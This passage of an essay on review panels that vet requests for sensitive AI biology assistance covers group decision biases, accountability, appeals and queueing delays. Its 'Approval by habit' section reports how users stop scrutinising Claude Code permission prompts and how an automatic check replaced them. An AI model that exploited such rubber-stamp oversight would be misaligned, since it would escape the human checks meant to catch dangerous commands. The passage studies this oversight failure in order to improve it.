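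Announcing votes at the start makes this worse. In the experiments in *Knowing others' preferences degrades the quality of group decisions* (Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, 2010), people who learned their colleagues' preferences early paid less attention to the facts that came up afterwards. In *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021), 40% of the face-to-face groups told to exchange facts before preferences found the best option, compared with 7% of those that began with preferences.

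Even 40% is not very good, and getting people to share more facts may not be enough. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) had 281 groups of five choose a city to host a sporting event. Only 31% of the groups without help chose the best city, and neither a reminder to share information nor a human facilitator improved on this. An AI facilitator, using a now-old model, got about three more of the 30 facts into the discussion but didn't improve the decisions either. Yet 60% of the groups without help had mentioned enough facts to find the best city by counting each city's pros and cons, so many groups evidently had the information they needed and didn't use it.

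Paying people doesn't seem to be enough to make groups choose well. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes, in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, paid people for choosing the best candidate, and groups still chose that candidate less often than they would have by guessing. Members could share only what they remembered, so reviewers should write their facts in a common list, noting whether each one counts for or against the request and whether anyone has verified it. They shouldn't simply add up the entries, since one forged letter matters more than several good references.

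There is a serious objection to the early private vote. Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2010), in *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles*, found that people rate facts that support their first preference more highly than facts that contradict it, and estimated that almost half of all groups would fail for this reason even if members exchanged every fact. But a reviewer who has read the file will have an opinion whether or not she writes it down, and without a written vote nobody could tell later whether she had changed her mind because of a fact or because of her colleagues.

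The panel can make the first vote less binding by letting reviewers answer "undecided" and name the fact that would settle the matter. It can also ask them to imagine that their decision has gone badly wrong and to explain why. Nicholson and colleagues found that this exercise improved information sharing and decisions in a hiring task. Reviewers should imagine both that they approved the virologist, who turned out to be an impostor, and that they turned away a real vaccine project, because imagining only the first may just make them more suspicious.

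### When discussion helps and when it spreads errors

Reviewers agree more after discussing a case, but that doesn't necessarily mean their judgments are more accurate. *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA* (2026) reports that in panels that allocate telescope time, if one reviewer put a proposal in the top tenth, the chance that another did too was 19% before discussion and 34% afterwards. In a 2000 study of medical care that Stelmakh and colleagues describe, reviewers who discussed a case in pairs agreed more with their partners, but no more with other pairs who had discussed the same case. If discussion had led them to the right answer, agreement between pairs should have increased too.

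Discussion helps when reviewers disagree because one of them has a checkable fact that the others lack. This matters a great deal under a 4-of-5 rule, because a single refusal can't block a request. If only the security specialist has found that the number listed for the "biosafety office" is a private mobile, his four colleagues will outvote him unless he tells them.

Discussion is more likely to do harm when all the reviewers have the same evidence but judge it differently. Their separate judgements are then worth more than a consensus, because a persuasive member can pass on a mistake to the rest. The panel should therefore discuss questions with a checkable answer, such as whether the laboratory has a licence for this virus, rather than whether the virologist seems trustworthy. *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* raises the possibility that groups overlook fewer of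 the facts that only some members know if they believe the problem has a demonstrably correct answer.

Discussing every case would also take a lot of time for a modest return. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* reports that some studies of grant panels estimate that discussion moved only 10–13% of proposals across the funding line. In the running example, five reviewers who erred independently would split on about 205 of the 500 requests. Discussing only those for half an hour each would take the five reviewers about 510 hours a year in total, compared with 1,250 hours for all 500.

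But a unanimous first vote isn't a safe reason to stop, since the three people judging the suspect were unanimous too. Reviewers should exchange written reasons in every case, then discuss the case if the votes are split or if anyone learns something from a colleague's reasons that could change the decision.

The second vote should be private, because many of Asch's subjects went along with a wrong majority when they had to answer aloud. A reviewer who changes from refusal to approval should name the fact that changed her mind, and if she can't, her refusal should stand. This makes it harder to talk someone into approving a request than into refusing it, which is reasonable because wrongly approving a request does much more harm than wrongly refusing one.

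Some organisations try to encourage dissent by appointing a devil's advocate, who argues against the favoured option whatever she believes. *Uncovering hidden profiles* reports an experiment in which this improved decisions but caused more personal conflict. Nicholson and colleagues cite another in which members assigned to argue for different candidates brought out more facts but chose no better, while genuine disagreement led members to bring out more facts and choose better. A panel will probably gain more from protecting members who really disagree than from appointing a devil's advocate.

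Recording their reasons also helps whoever handles the case next. When the virologist applies to renew her access after six months, the new reviewers can read that the security specialist objected to a shared account and check that the virologist still has her own.

### Why rare malicious requests are easy to miss

Reviewers need enough working time for each case, meaning time spent judging it rather than time the requester waits. They also have to stay alert for malicious requests, which they rarely see. If the same five people judge all 500 requests, they will see a malicious one about every five weeks.

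People who search images for rare things miss many of them. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search for target objects in an artificial baggage-screening task. When the researchers cut the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets volunteers missed rose fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the same tendency.

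*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that when targets are rare, people become much more reluctant to report one but not reliably worse at telling targets from other things. Most of the studies used targets that appeared 2–5% of the time, which is close to the panel's 2%. The true effect may be smaller than the published one, because small studies reported the most extreme results.

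A similar change on the panel would be dangerous and hard to notice. Suppose each reviewer can still tell malicious requests from legitimate ones as well as before, but now approves 30% of malicious requests instead of 10%. Under the usual statistical model of such judgements, each reviewer would also approve about 98% of legitimate requests instead of 90%. With a 4-of-5 rule, wrongful refusals would fall from 40 a year to about two, and the developer might think the panel had improved. But the panel would grant 3.1% of malicious requests instead of 0.046%, and it would score −2.1 on the β measure, far worse than refusing everyone. Requiring all five approvals would bring the score back up to 0.66, because a stricter rule compensates for reviewers who are too willing to approve.

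Reviewing a file differs from scanning an image, however, and panels usually get little feedback. Caruso and colleagues found a larger effect when people learned after every image whether they had been right, because they were repeatedly told that nothing was there. Without feedback, the effect disappeared in some studies and reversed in certain sorting tasks, where people began to count more and more harmless things as examples of the rare category. Reviewers who rarely learn how their cases turned out might therefore become too suspicious instead of too lenient, and a developer has to test its own reviewers to find out.

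Slowing people down is not a reliable remedy. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven remedies, including slower responses and two people searching together. Only inserting short periods with many targets and feedback helped, and this also caused more false alarms. Placing fabricated requests among the real ones might have a similar effect on a panel.

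*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes missed rare targets to lapses of attention, based on an experiment with 60 people. If this is right, reviewers need breaks and engaging tasks more than they need extra time on each file.

### Approval by habit

People who approve nearly everything can also stop reading what they approve. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accept 97% of these prompts. That rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most commands are harmless, and even a perfect panel in the running example would approve 98% of its cases.

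An experiment with 1,053 paid testers gives better evidence. Partway through a programming session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue or habit may explain the decline, or the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. The testers also had less to lose because they worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects. Anthropic published these results to support replacing the prompts with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

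Panel reviewers will probably be more careful than these testers because they work under different conditions. A permission prompt interrupts someone who wants to get on with her own work. She decides alone, often in seconds, and may face hundreds of prompts a day. A panel reviewer judges about two cases a day, has no project that depends on the answer and must give reasons. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval, which suggests that people examine larger decisions more closely, although they may reject a plan simply because they want something else.

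The 13.6% figure is therefore a poor forecast for a panel. But the difference between a panel and the testers depends on working conditions. If the developer gave each reviewer 30 cases a day and a form with two boxes to tick, the panel would soon resemble the testers, or the Sydney nurses who almost never did the independent checks their hospital required.

### Setting a reading time, a daily limit and a rule for questions

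No study gives the right number of minutes for a request file, but a developer can estimate a minimum from the reviewers' tasks. A reviewer who reads 200 words a minute needs half an hour to read a 6,000-word file. Comparing the project plan with the help requested, looking at what staff have verified and reading earlier applications might take her ten minutes each. Writing down her reasons takes another 15. That makes 75 minutes before she hears from anyone else, and leaves 45 minutes of the two hours for her colleagues' reasons, any discussion and the second vote.

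The developer should test the 75-minute minimum on fabricated files that contain known contradictions. If reviewers who take 75 minutes miss many contradictions that slower colleagues find, the minimum is too short. A timer alone would achieve little, since a reviewer can leave a file open while doing something else. She should also have to cite the page that supports each of her reasons, and if she finishes in far less than the minimum time, someone else should read the case as well.

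Reviewers also need training and support like that described in *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios*, a review of deaths in English hospitals. Its 67 reviewers were experienced doctors who had a day's training, written guidance and a structured form. They could ask for missing records, and they discussed every death that seemed at all avoidable with an expert reviewer.

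At two hours a case, a reviewer could judge three cases in six hours of concentrated work. The 500 requests average 2.3 per day over 220 working days, so a limit of three a day leaves some room for busy days. A limit of two would allow only 440 cases a year, and the developer would need more reviewers. To check whether three is too many, the developer can give reviewers their cases in random order and compare approval rates for the first and third cases of the day. Random order makes the cases equally good on average, so if reviewers approve clearly more of the third ones, they are probably getting tired or hurrying.

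The panel should ask the requester for more information when a specific missing fact could change the decision and someone other than the requester can confirm it. Suppose the first votes are three to two in favour, which puts the odds that the request is legitimate at 441 to 1, and approval requires better than 5,000 to 1. A further check could justify approval only if legitimate requesters were at least 12 times as likely to pass it as malicious ones. The panel could ask for the project's biosafety approval and have staff confirm it with the committee that issued it. If 96% of legitimate requesters and 5% of malicious ones would pass this check, passing raises the odds to about 8,500 to 1, and the panel can grant the request.

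In the running example, about 36 legitimate requests a year would get a three-to-two vote. Asking this question each time would reduce wrongful refusals from 40 to about six. Wrongful grants would almost double, to about one every 115 years if all errors were independent. The panel shouldn't tell the requester which answer would satisfy it, because an impostor could then give that answer. It should also ask all its questions at once, so that an honest requester doesn't have to answer a new one every week.

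## Who answers for a decision

A panel prevents one person from granting access alone, but it lets each member feel that the others are responsible for the decision. If four reviewers approve an impostor, each can point to three colleagues who agreed.

El Zein, Bahrami and Hertwig argue in *Shared responsibility in collective decisions* that sharing a difficult decision reduces the regret, punishment and stress that follow if it turns out badly. This may be partly why people choose to decide together. Sharing responsibility can help a review panel somewhat, because a reviewer who expected to carry all the blame for an attack might refuse every request. But a reviewer who shares the blame may also take less care.

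### Do experts in small groups take less care?

Psychologists call this loss of personal responsibility *diffusion of responsibility*. The best-known research concerns bystanders, who are less likely to act when other people are present. Reviewers differ from bystanders because they know the job is theirs and each has to vote.

People who have to choose can still behave worse in a group. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, offered people money if they agreed to the killing of a mouse. Some decided alone about one mouse. Others decided at the same time in groups of eight about eight mice, all of which died if even one member agreed. Significantly more people agreed in the groups, where each could suppose that someone else would agree anyway. Rival developers who offer the same capability can use that excuse. A reviewer under a 4-of-5 rule can't,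 but she could excuse approving a doubtful request by supposing that her colleagues will stop it.

Evidence from skilled work is less alarming. Programmers at Meta can ask a whole team to review a software change without specifying who will do it. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (2023) describes a randomised trial with 12,500 programmers. When programmers in one half of the trial asked only a team, the system also named one suitable person. Time in review fell by 11.6%, with no significant change in how long reviewers spent examining each piece of code. Naming someone apparently made reviews start sooner, but the trial didn't measure how many faults the reviewers missed.

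Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, measured care more directly. Volunteers searched images resembling mammograms for rare targets, either alone or as one of two inspectors working in turn. When the second inspectors couldn't see what the first had marked, neither group showed any sign of slacking. When the second inspectors could see the marks, they searched for less time but found about as many targets and raised fewer false alarms. Pairs outperformed single inspectors in both conditions. Cymek also describes a study in which people who checked a document after a colleague spent less time and missed more errors only when the colleague was highly reliable.

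People in small groups therefore don't always take less care, and having them vote privately first should prevent some of the decline. According to *Making better decisions in groups*, people are more likely to slack off if they believe that nobody can identify their contribution or that the group can do without it. A developer can counter both beliefs by recording each vote separately and making one reviewer answerable for each part of the case. The biologist could answer for whether the project needs the help, and the security specialist for whether the account is safe. All five reviewers should still judge the whole request, or they will have an excuse to skip the parts assigned to someone else.

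### Answering for the outcome or for the process

A person can answer for the *outcome* of a decision, which means accounting for how it turned out, or for the *process*, which means explaining how she reached it. If the biologist approves an impostor whose papers no reasonable check would have exposed, he has failed by outcome but not by process. Approving the real virologist without opening her file would be a failure of process only.

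In 1999 the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research on how people's judgement changes when they expect to answer for it, and found mixed effects. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, list experiments in which accountability made people estimate probabilities more accurately and take contrary evidence more seriously. In other experiments it made them defensive, or more committed to a failing course.

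Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability don't improve judgement. Accountability helps when people expect, before they decide, to answer to an audience they respect and whose views they don't know. They must also feel no pressure to justify what they have already said or done. A developer could come close to this by telling reviewers at the start that an outside auditor may ask them to explain any case. The auditor should not reveal whether she thinks the panel is too strict or too lenient, because reviewers could then give her what she wants.

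Early experiments mostly favoured process accountability, but Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, doubt that the results carry over to organisations. Participants usually didn't know which procedures their evaluators would approve of, so they had to think carefully about how to defend their choices. But an employee who knows the checklist their evaluators use can satisfy it without thinking.

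Later tests gave outcome accountability more support. In three experiments, *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) found that process accountability improved judgement on simple tasks, but this advantage didn't extend to complex ones.

Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, ran a much longer test, in which 1,850 volunteers forecast world events for ten months. The researchers scored each group's average forecast from 0 (perfect) to 2. The group accountable for accuracy scored 0.277, the group accountable for its reasoning scored 0.330, and the group accountable for both scored 0.297. But accountability for reasoning made people better at sharing useful knowledge, which also matters on a panel.

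Sharon, Drach-Zahavy and Srulovici (2022), in *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance*, combined nine experiments, including this one, with a total of 1,080 participants. They found no overall difference in performance between outcome and process accountability. People performed better under outcome accountability on complex tasks and under process accountability on simple ones, but results varied widely even among tasks of similar complexity.

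Reviewers should answer mainly for the process, and for outcomes only where the developer knows the right answer, as it does with fabricated requests. The forecasting results might seem to favour outcome accountability here, because judging a request file is a complex task. But the forecasters learned about three times a month how accurate they had been, while a panel may never learn whether it approved an impostor. Accuracy would also be a poor measure, because a reviewer who approved every request unread would be right 98% of the time. A named executive should answer for the programme's overall results, because she chooses the approval rule, hires the reviewers and sets their workload.

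### Why refusing is safer for the reviewer

A reviewer is more likely to be blamed for a wrongful grant, which may cause a public scandal, than for a wrongful refusal, which usually disappoints a scientist whom nobody hears about. Suppose the developer thinks a wrongful grant is 5,000 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, and discovers every wrongful grant but only one in 50 wrongful refusals. A reviewer who mainly wants to avoid blame then has reason to treat a wrongful grant as 250,000 times as bad.

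A reviewer can protect herself by demanding stronger evidence before she approves. Tetlock and Mellers point out that unless accountability improves people's ability or information, it can only change the mix of their errors. In the running example, suppose each reviewer becomes defensive and approves 70% of legitimate requests instead of 90%. Under the usual statistical model, she would also approve about 2% of malicious ones instead of 10%. With a 4-of-5 rule, wrongful refusals would rise from 40 a year to 231. The panel would avoid about one wrongful grant every 217 years, but would still approve any forgery good enough to deceive everyone. At the developer's own ratio, that reduction in wrongful grants would offset only 23 wrongful refusals a year.

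Other influences push toward approval. The developer earns money from approvals, and reviewers who rarely see a malicious request may become too lenient. Counting refusals helps show which influences are stronger. The panel in the example would refuse about 50 requesters a year, made up of 40 honest ones and nearly all 10 malicious ones. The defensive panel would refuse about 241, and the lenient panel described earlier about 12. The number could also change because the applicants changed, so a change is a reason to investigate rather than proof that the panel's standards have shifted. The developer should also count people who withdraw, since some give up because the panel keeps asking for more.

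Appeals reveal some wrongful refusals, but many honest requesters won't bother to appeal, so the developer could also send ten randomly chosen refusals a year to new reviewers. Even if the original panel had worked as intended, the new reviewers would approve about seven of the ten, because a strict rule turns away many more honest people than malicious ones. Punishing reviewers for every reversal would therefore be a mistake. A steady rise in refusals, most of which new reviewers would reverse, is better evidence that the panel has become defensive.

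### Who should hear an appeal?

The original panel knows the case and can quickly correct a plain mistake, such as a misread date. But it would have to judge its own earlier decision, and Tetlock found that accountability doesn't help when people are under pressure to justify a past position. Any appeal that disputes the panel's judgement should go to new reviewers. They shouldn't see the earlier votes before casting their own, since Cymek's second inspectors searched less when they could see the first inspectors' marks.

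Sending appeals to new reviewers gives an impostor another chance. Suppose all 50 refused requesters appeal to five new reviewers, whose errors are unrelated to the original five's. If the new panel's 4-of-5 vote replaces the old one, it will grant about 37 of the 40 honest requests, but wrongful grants will almost double.

The developer can avoid most of this by adding up both sets of votes and requiring seven approvals out of ten. With seven approvals, the odds that a request is legitimate are 321,489 to 1, but with six they are only 3,969 to 1, short of the 5,000 to 1 that the developer needs. A request that originally got three approvals would need four more, and one that got two would need all five. A request with one approval or none could succeed only with new evidence that staff had verified. About 35 of the 40 honest requesters would win their appeals, and wrongful grants would rise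 by only about 1%.

Fewer would win in practice, because the requests that one panel refuses are probably harder to judge than most. Hearing all 50 appeals would take 500 hours a year and make requesters wait longer. If the panel already asks for missing evidence when it splits three to two in favour, only about six honest requesters a year would have reason to appeal.

### What to reveal, and to whom

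Naming reviewers makes them easier to hold responsible, and a requester who knows the names can point out a conflict of interest. But a malicious requester could also use the names to threaten or bribe reviewers, and a junior reviewer may hesitate to refuse a powerful scientist who will find out who refused. The developer can get most of the benefits of both naming and anonymity by giving the auditor the names and the requester only the reviewers' fields of expertise. The requester could still list people who shouldn't judge the case.

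The panel should record each member's vote but announce only a collective decision. The individual records let the auditor see who approves everything and who never dissents. Publishing them would expose dissenters to pressure and show a refused impostor how close she came to approval.

It is harder to decide how fully a panel should explain its decisions. Carter and Butchello want platforms that host biological AI tools to use transparent, defensible and consistently applied criteria. Outsiders can't check that criteria are applied consistently if they never see the reasons. An honest requester who is refused also needs to know what to correct. But impostors would learn from detailed reasons which documents the panel trusts.

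Sometimes the reasons for a refusal are dangerous to share. If the panel refused a request because two harmless-looking steps in the plan would together make a virus more dangerous, explaining this would give the requester the idea. The panel should then seal the full reasons so that only the appeal reviewers and the auditor can read them. It should use the same standard wording every time to tell the requester that it refused because of the project's content, and say separately if it couldn't confirm her identity or employer.

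Sealing the panel's reasons makes an appeal less fair, because the requester can't answer an objection she hasn't seen. Someone independent of the panel, with permission to read the sealed reasons, could argue her side. The developer could publish yearly counts and invented or anonymised examples. The Institute for Progress similarly suggested, for pathogen research, publishing a collection of examples of strong institutional review and debriefing each institution after an audit.

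### The decision record

The record should let a stranger reconstruct the decision without asking anyone who made it. The table shows the record of the virologist's request to renew her access after six months. Five reviewers judge the request under a 4-of-5 rule.

| Field | What it contains | Entry for the virologist's renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Case | Number, dates, earlier requests | Request 212; received 1 June, decided 12 June; renews request 87 |
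| Request | Requester, access, purpose | University virologist; six more months of unrestricted biology assistance; vaccine design |
| Worst case | Most dangerous help the access would unlock | General category: evading immunity. Details sealed |
| Verified facts | Each fact, who checked it and how | Employment: staff member A, through the university switchboard. Personal account: staff member B, from login records |
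| Unverified claims | Statements nobody has confirmed | The project will end in December |
| Reviewers | Code numbers, conflicts, substitutes | R2, R5, R9, R11, R14. R3 stepped aside as a former co-author |
| First votes | Each private vote, with a reason and page | R2, R5, R9 approve: the questions fit the plan (p. 6). R11 refuses: no biosafety approval for a new strain (p. 14). R14 refuses: the ordinary model could answer most of the questions (p. 9) |
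| Questions | What the panel asked, and who confirmed the answer | Is there biosafety approval for the new strain? Yes; the committee confirmed it to staff member B |
| Final votes | Each vote, and the fact behind any change | R11 approves because of the committee's answer. R14 still refuses |
| Decision | Result and limits | Granted by four votes to one, for six months, on a personal account |
| Message | Exact words sent to the requester | "Approved until 12 December, for the named user only." |
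| Follow-up | Who carries out the decision; later appeals, audits or misuse | The access manager closes the account on 12 December unless a panel renews it. No appeal or misuse so far |

The system should lock the first votes before reviewers see one another's reasons, so that nobody can later adjust a vote to fit the outcome. If an official overrules the panel, the record should also include that person's name and reasons. The auditor should keep a separate list that matches code numbers to names. The form's wording may also matter, since Patil and colleagues point out that asking people to help others understand their view sends a friendlier signal than telling them to defend it.

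Reviewers can fill in even a good form without thinking, and could easily paste the same reason into every record. Tetlock and Mellers report the worry that process accountability can become a show of rigour meant to deflect awkward questions. The auditor should therefore check a random sample of records to see whether the cited pages support the reasons, much as the Justice Department's auditors compared the FBI's surveillance applications with their supporting files.

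## Waiting times, deadlines and emergency access

Extra approvals, fuller records and appeals make a panel more accountable, but they also delay honest requesters. Whether a safeguard is worth having depends partly on how many days it adds and how much harm the delay does.

Suppose an honest requester loses 180 days of access if she is wrongly refused, and one day for each day she waits. If a wrongful refusal counts as one unit of harm, delaying all 490 honest requests by a day causes about 2.7 units of harm a year. Verifying facts at their source might add ten days while universities reply, which would cause about 27 units. But verification that exposed nine in ten of the forgeries in the earlier example would prevent about 900 units a year, because a wrongful grant counts as 5,000 units. On these assumptions, verification prevents far more harm than the delay causes.

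The average doesn't show how much the harm from delay varies, though. A ten-day wait does little harm to a virologist planning next year's experiments, but it could do a great deal, mostly to the public, if she were designing a vaccine against a virus that was already spreading.

### Slow reviewers and long queues

Suppose each of five reviewers takes two days on average to answer, and the times follow an exponential distribution, so most answers come quickly and a few come very late. The first reply takes an average of 2/5 of a day. The next takes another 2/4 of a day, because only four people are left, and so on until the last reviewer, who takes another two days. All five answers therefore take an average of 2 × (1/5 + 1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2 + 1), or about 4.6 days, and the first four take about 2.6.

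If the reviewers worked one after another, the same five answers would take ten days. Reviewing in parallel takes more work, as the earlier comparison showed, but it more than halves the wait.

Under the 4-of-5 rule, the panel could also stop as soon as the result was certain. An honest request would then take about 3.1 days on average, because the fifth vote matters only when the first four split three to one. But the fifth reviewer may be the one who noticed the private mobile number, and if the panel stopped early, the others would never hear about it. It is usually better to wait for her but set a deadline. If a substitute replaced any reviewer who hadn't answered within a week, about one case in seven would need one.

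A request may also have to wait before anyone starts on it. In the simplest queueing model, requests arrive at random, the panel handles them one at a time in order of arrival, and the time each one takes follows an exponential distribution. If λ requests arrive each week and the panel can decide μ, the average time from arrival to decision is 1 ÷ (μ − λ) weeks.

In the running example, 500 requests a year is about 9.6 a week. If a panel can decide 10 a week, requests take an average of 2.6 weeks from submission to decision, compared with three days if it can decide 12. The slower panel is busy 96% of the time, so it has almost no spare time to catch up after a bad week.

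Safeguards can use up this spare capacity. The table shows the effect when the panel that can decide 12 requests a week spends an extra 15 minutes on record-keeping for each two-hour case, hears 50 appeals a year, or does both.

| Panel's work | Cases arriving per week | Cases it can decide per week | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests only | 9.6 | 12 | 3 days |
| With 50 appeals a year | 10.6 | 12 | 5 days |
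| With longer records | 9.6 | 10.7 | 7 days |
| With both | 10.6 | 10.7 | 11 weeks |

Appeals are worth adding to the ordinary workload because they could reverse up to 35 wrongful refusals, while delaying each request by about two days and causing roughly five units of harm a year. But if the panel has already adopted the longer records, the same appeals add ten weeks of delay and about 194 units of harm. In that case, the developer should hire more reviewers or shorten the records before it hears any appeals.

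These are long-run averages, and a real panel would take many months to build up an 11-week queue. A panel that adopts a new safeguard may therefore seem to be coping at first and fall badly behind a year later.

### How long real reviews take

In July 2026 the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* replaced the 2024 policy and set a deadline for reviewing dangerous pathogen research. It bans federal funding for experiments that would make a pathogen more dangerous in any of seven ways, such as by making it spread more easily, if the result could seriously harm society. Research that might have such a result needs a recommendation from a single independent review body, which should answer within 90 days "to the extent practicable".

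The policy gave agencies 90 days to set up the body and 120 days, until 17 November, to issue guidance to research institutions, although another passage allows 180 days for the guidance. Meanwhile, a 2025 executive order's suspension of such research remains in force. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) announced the policy to grant holders on 28 July. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes, still listed the policy under future changes and described the affected NIH research as paused until NIH set its own requirements.

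Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 would stay suspended. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Many of these projects have probably waited more than a year for a procedure meant to take 90 days. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*) that the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research into preventing and treating illness. Even people who think some of these experiments should never be done have reason to want a quick decision on the rest.

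Committees that control genetic data are usually faster. Lawson, Rahimzadeh and colleagues surveyed 35 committee members around the world in 2022 for *Achieving Procedural Parity in Managing Access to Genomic and Related Health Data* (2024). About 42% said their committee took a week or less to review a request, 30% said two or three weeks, and 27% said at least a month. The full committee reviewed each request in 37% of cases, and 41% of members said decisions had to be unanimous.

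The most common cause of delay was an incomplete application, which 71% of members mentioned. Only 29% mentioned disagreement about what the data could be used for. A developer that wants quicker decisions should therefore probably improve its form before it changes its voting rule. This work was also outside most members' job descriptions, so some requests may have waited until somebody had time.

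Recent papers give waiting times for requests to reuse their data. *Recurrent intra-tumour heterogeneity is a hallmark of metastatic prostate cancer* gives an average of 14 business days for a response. *Loss-of-function variants in the CAPN1 activator CD99L2 cause X-linked spastic ataxia* gives a wait of up to eight weeks.

Where an ethics board must approve, the wait can be longer. *Integrating whole genome and transcriptome sequencing to characterize the genetic architecture* gives three to nine weeks for an approval process that includes one. *Real-world clinical utility of tumor whole-genome sequencing in solid cancers* reports that researchers who apply through the ethics board at the Netherlands Cancer Institute get a first response in four to six weeks. The whole process takes four to six months because the two institutions must also agree on a data transfer contract, so a faster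 vote would hardly help the researcher. The developer should therefore measure the time until the virologist can use her account as well as the time until the panel votes.

### Export licences and the 90-day limit

Export licensing has the most detailed timetable of these systems. American companies need a licence to send certain dual-use goods abroad, and several government departments may review each application. *Executive Order 12981* (Clinton, 1995) set a time limit for every stage.

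| Stage | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| The Commerce Department checks the application and refers it to other agencies | 9 | 9 |
| The agencies recommend approval or refusal | 30 | 39 |
| If they disagree, the chair of an operating committee decides | 14 | 53 |
| An agency that disagrees may appeal | 5 | 58 |
| A committee of assistant secretaries votes | 11 | 69 |
| An agency that still disagrees may appeal | 5 | 74 |
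| A board of department heads votes | 11 | 85 |
| A department head who disagrees may appeal to the president | 5 | 90 |

The stages add up to exactly 90 days, the limit for settling an application or referring it to the president. A presidential appointee must sign an agency's first appeal and the head of the department must sign the second, which should discourage agencies from appealing over minor matters. The Bureau of Industry and Security's current *Operating Committee (OC)* page describes the same first step, where the applicant can also present information in person.

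The reported average processing time is still well within the system's limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* gives an average of 62 days for about 30,500 applications in 2025, up from 60 days in 2024 and 38 days in 2023.

Many companies report much worse delays. Zheng (2026), in *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China*, cites a business council's July survey of 31 companies, in which 31% had applications pending for one to two years. In CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey of 31 exporters from early 2026, 56% reported average waits of more than 180 days, and 54% said they had lost business because of delays.

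Both surveys are small, and companies with complaints were more likely to answer. About two-thirds of the companies in the CSIS survey were in the semiconductor industry, where applications to export to China raise difficult security questions. But the official average and the complaints can both be accurate, because the bureau averages only the applications it has processed. An application that has been pending for two years doesn't affect the figure until the bureau decides it. The developer should therefore publish the age of its oldest undecided requests alongside its average.

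The timetable also doesn't prevent delays by senior officials. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* reports that in early 2025 officials told licensing officers to suspend all processing, and that the pause lasted months. Several companies told CSIS that applications for China were waiting at the final stage for guidance from the bureau's leaders. A letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) criticizes the bureau for reportedly holding routine applications indefinitely despite the 90-day limit. Appeals begin when agencies disagree with a decision, so they don't help an applicant when the department in charge never makes one. Clinton's order also states that it gives nobody an enforceable right against the government.

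The UK government's *Strategic export controls commentary* (2026) reports that officials closed 53% of standard applications in one of their licensing systems within 20 working days in 2025, and 91% within 60. These two figures help a company plan better than an average would, because they show that about one application in 11 took longer than 60 working days.

### What should happen when a deadline passes

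Setting a deadline doesn't increase the number of requests a panel can decide. In the queueing model, the panel that can decide 12 requests a week would miss a two-week deadline about four times a year, while the panel that can decide 10 would miss it about 232 times. For the slower panel, what happened to requests that missed the deadline would matter more than the deadline itself.

Suppose 25 requests a year miss the deadline, and 2% of them are malicious, as in the panel's caseload as a whole. If the developer approved them automatically, it would wrongly grant about one request every two years, causing an average of about 2,500 units of harm a year. Refusing them all would turn away 24 or 25 honest requesters a year and cause about 25 units of harm. Automatic approval is about a hundred times worse, and an impostor could make it worse by sending a long, confusing file and answering questions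 slowly so that the review misses the deadline.

Automatic refusal is safer for the public but gives reviewers a bad incentive. A reviewer who doesn't want to put her name to a refusal can do nothing, and the requester gets no reason and has nothing to appeal against. *The Dementias Platform UK (DPUK) Data Portal* describes a system that lets researchers apply to the committees of many separate health studies. The committees take a median of 28 days to respond and an average of 40. If a committee hasn't responded within 200 days, the platform considers the project closed. This keeps the records up to date, but the researcher has waited more than six months without learning anything about the merits of her request.

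The new pathogen policy comes close to automatic refusal, though it doesn't state this. Research that might be dangerous can't be funded without the review body's recommendation. The policy has no provision for when 90 days pass without one, so the research waits.

Escalation passes the case to someone more senior, who must then decide it. The US committee that lists foreign companies subject to export restrictions works this way. According to CustomsMobile, it must vote within 30 days unless all its members agree to wait, and if any stage reaches its deadline without a majority decision, the matter goes to the next level. If the developer sent 25 late requests a year to five substitute reviewers, the reviews would take about 250 hours, which is a reasonable amount of time to spend to avoid both kinds of automatic decision.

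Even so, the person at the top can let a case sit, as export licensing suggests. A case that reaches the final deadline should therefore be refused, with an executive required to sign the refusal and the requester free to reapply at once. The executive would have to explain a large number of these refusals to the auditor, which would give her a reason to ask for more reviewers.

In export licensing, an agency that doesn't send a reasoned recommendation within 30 days counts as having no objection. This works tolerably well because the agency is advising the Commerce Department, which still has to decide. Panel members make the decision themselves, so counting one member's silence as approval would let a request pass with only three people in favour.

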